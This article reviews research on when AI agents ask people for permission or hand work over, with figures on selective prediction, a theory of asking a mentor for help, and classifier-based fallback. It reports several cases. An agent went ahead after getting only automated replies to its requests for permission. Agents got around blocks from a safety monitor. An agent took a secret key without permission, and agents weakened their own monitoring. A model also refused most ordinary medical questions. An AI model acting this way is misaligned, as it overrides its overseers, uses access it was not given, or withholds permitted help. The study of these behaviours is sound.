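These figures show that the agent asks more often when tasks are harder, but they don't show whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the rate. The data also leave out cases where the agent should have asked but didn't. Claude sorted the reasons because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

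Few actions by agents seem to be irreversible. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, a task with 200 actions would include one or two such actions on average.

### Asking for permission and going ahead anyway

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed a test of what an agent does after it asks, and OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results in the model's system card in September 2026. AISI gave Astra very hard simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, but other language models produced all the responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

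When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted against systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI also studied a subset of runs in which such behaviour was more likely. In all of them, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after identifying them as automated in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 27% is a share of all runs in the subset or only of those in which Astra asked. If it is a share of all runs, Astra went ahead without a real answer in about a third of the runs in which it had asked.

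An agent that asks a person whether to continue defers to them only if it continues after a yes and stops after a no or no reply. If it would continue regardless, asking gives the person no control over the outcome. Counting how often an agent asks doesn't show whether it defers, so a tester has to vary the reply and check whether the agent's actions change.

Training might produce this gap if it includes many tasks in which nobody can reply. An agent that waits for an answer would then never finish, while one that asks and continues would sometimes succeed. AISI's test doesn't show whether this happened with Astra.

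The simulation also makes the results harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in it. If it acted outside the exercise only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test is weaker evidence about ordinary use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

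AISI found that Astra acted this way in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In two of OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra respected limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test began just after a second model had blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The other began after a warning or an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. In both tests the agent had received a signal to stop, whereas AISI's original instructions left the matter open. Astra may have become better at obeying such signals without becoming better at handling situations where it gets none.

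### When the instructions don't say

OpenAI similarly attributes much of the misbehaviour it sees in coding to its models trying too hard to finish and treating any action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. This behaviour is a default, just as guessing is when a model is asked for a birthday it hasn't learned.

In the more than 54,000 recreated coding sessions from inside OpenAI, the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

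When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although this was still rare. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents considered whether to preserve a safeguard, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

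Training for longer tasks may make agents less likely to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while a model designed to work alone for very long periods often kept trying. Developers want an agent to persist when a program fails to run, but not when it lacks permission. An error message may not make clear which problem has occurred.

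One remedy is to state in the prompt when the agent must ask a person. OpenAI trains its recent models to follow these confirmation policies, which might require approval before the agent makes a purchase or sends certain messages. It tested the effect of the policies in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could still be completed safely. The table shows how often each model caused an unwanted outcome.

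| Model | All unwanted outcomes: no policy → policy | Unauthorized transactions: no policy → policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% → 7.2% | 33.5% → 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% → 5.7% | 24.6% → 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% → 8.0% | 38.0% → 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% → 3.0% | 6.8% → 4.3% |

The policy more than halved unwanted outcomes for the three GPT-5.6 models. Astra did better without the policy than any of them did with it, so OpenAI seems to have trained much of the caution into the model itself. But the policy didn't help Astra with everything, since its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The figures count only bad outcomes, so they don't measure how often the models asked for unnecessary approval.

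### Training a model to choose which cases to hand over

Another approach is to have the model attempt every case and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk, the share of those it gets wrong. A stricter cut-off on the model's confidence lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

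Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained models directly for this trade-off. Their measure is the average risk, or error rate, over all levels of coverage. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer is its third most confident, the error rates for its top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.15. If the wrong answer is its least confident, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average about 0.06. The model gets three answers right in both cases, but in the second a confidence cut-off can remove the mistake without losing a right answer.

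During reinforcement learning, the model gave a confidence with each answer, and a program ranked 1,536 answers at a time from least to most confident. A right answer earned a number of points that depended on its rank, and a wrong answer lost the same number. With N answers, the one at rank r counts for

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

With four answers, the points are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from least to most confident. A mistake on the most confident answer therefore loses about eight times as many points as a mistake on the least confident one. Only the order of confidence matters, so the stated confidence doesn't have to match how often the model is right.

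Luo, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA with three different rewards. On the 10% of questions each model was most confident about, the model trained with their new reward got 66.0% right, compared with 45.5% for a model rewarded only for right answers and 53.5% for one also rewarded for calibrated confidence. The three models were about equally accurate when they had to answer every question, so the gain came mostly from better ranking of answers by confidence. On the most confident 10% of questions from six other datasets, the new method got 62.0% right. The model rewarded only for right answers got 52.6%, but the original model had already scored 59.1%, just 2.9 points below the new method.

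The researchers then tested these models on 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. The models got 57% to 59% right when they answered everything, and the target was 75%. The researchers used separate questions to choose a cut-off for each model that should meet this target. The model trained for selective prediction got 78.9% right, but it answered only 3.0% of the questions, or about 38, and left more than 1,200 for a person. The model trained for calibration answered 1.4% and missed the target, with 72.2% right.

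This system would save a doctor very little work. Its accuracy is also uncertain, because with only 38 answers the true figure could plausibly lie between about 64% and 89%. Luo, Wu and colleagues expect a stronger model to answer more cases itself at the same risk, and note that answering only a small share of cases may be acceptable where mistakes are very serious.

No doctors took part in the test, so it measured which cases the model would hand over but not what happened to those cases afterwards. The method also needs answers that a program can check, and the researchers did not extend it to conversations with several turns. An agent halfway through a task has to hand over its unfinished work and explain what it has already changed, which is harder than passing on an exam question.

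### A theory of asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under certain assumptions, an agent can ask for help less and less often and still be safe. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair, which includes a serious medical error as well as larger disasters.

At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all the steps, and its regret is

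(the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (the agent's overall chance).

The aim is an agent whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

Most theories of learning by trial and error require only that the average loss per step approaches zero. An agent that makes 10 mistakes in 100 steps and 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps lowers its error rate from 10% to 1%, but that improvement doesn't help if any one of those mistakes is fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk beyond the mentor's own to approach zero.

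The agent can't learn by trying things, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. The researchers assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe there, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

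where L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.2 apart, using the advice from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points. An agent can then rely on earlier advice in familiar situations and ask in those far from anything it has asked about.

Local generalization alone isn't enough. The researchers proved that, in the general case, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent must also know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are recoverable. Depending on how simple the set is, the researchers may also have to assume that no opponent can choose the exact situations the agent will face. With these assumptions, their algorithm achieves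 both aims.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be about as careless. It also applies only as the number of steps grows without limit, and gives no practical estimate of how many questions a particular coding agent would ask. The similarity assumption is hard to satisfy in software, where the commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a single word. It can hold only if the description of the situation makes the two cases very different.

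The model also treats asking as deferring. When the agent asks, the mentor always replies, and the mentor's action counts for that step. Astra's users sometimes sent no real reply, and Astra went ahead anyway. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that does this, however well it recognizes unfamiliar situations.

### Handover built outside the model

A developer can also have a separate system, rather than the model itself, decide when to hand over a task. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. As *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains, separate classifiers screen each request for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models before it reaches Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

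The handover doesn't happen everywhere. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable on eight collections of medical and biological questions. Fable refused 1,945 of them, and the system's records listed it as the responding model each time, so none had gone to Opus. This is probably because the researchers used Anthropic's programming interface, which refuses flagged requests unless the developer has switched the fallback on.

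This setting can greatly affect results. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured Fable's accuracy at 93% with the fallback on and 56% when refusals were counted as failures. In the biomedical study's test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable refused 99.4% of the cases. Opus 4.8 refused none and listed the right disease among its ten suggestions 57% of the time.

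This handover happens for safety reasons, not because the model lacks knowledge. On a set of medical exam questions, Fable failed to give a correct answer 258 times, mostly because it refused. The three other models in the study all answered correctly in 215 of those cases, so the questions were not especially hard. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable got 96.6% right when it answered. The handover passes a question to a model that knows less but is safer to use on the topic, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge would normally pass it to someone who knows more. The handover also does little to reduce guessing, since Fable 5.1 has a similar fallback and still had a high hallucination rate.

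Unlike training, an outside handover has the advantage of not depending on the model choosing to wait. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, so the agent can't treat silence as permission while that setting is on. But users turn it off more often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But an interruption helps only if the person notices the problem before the agent does something irreversible.
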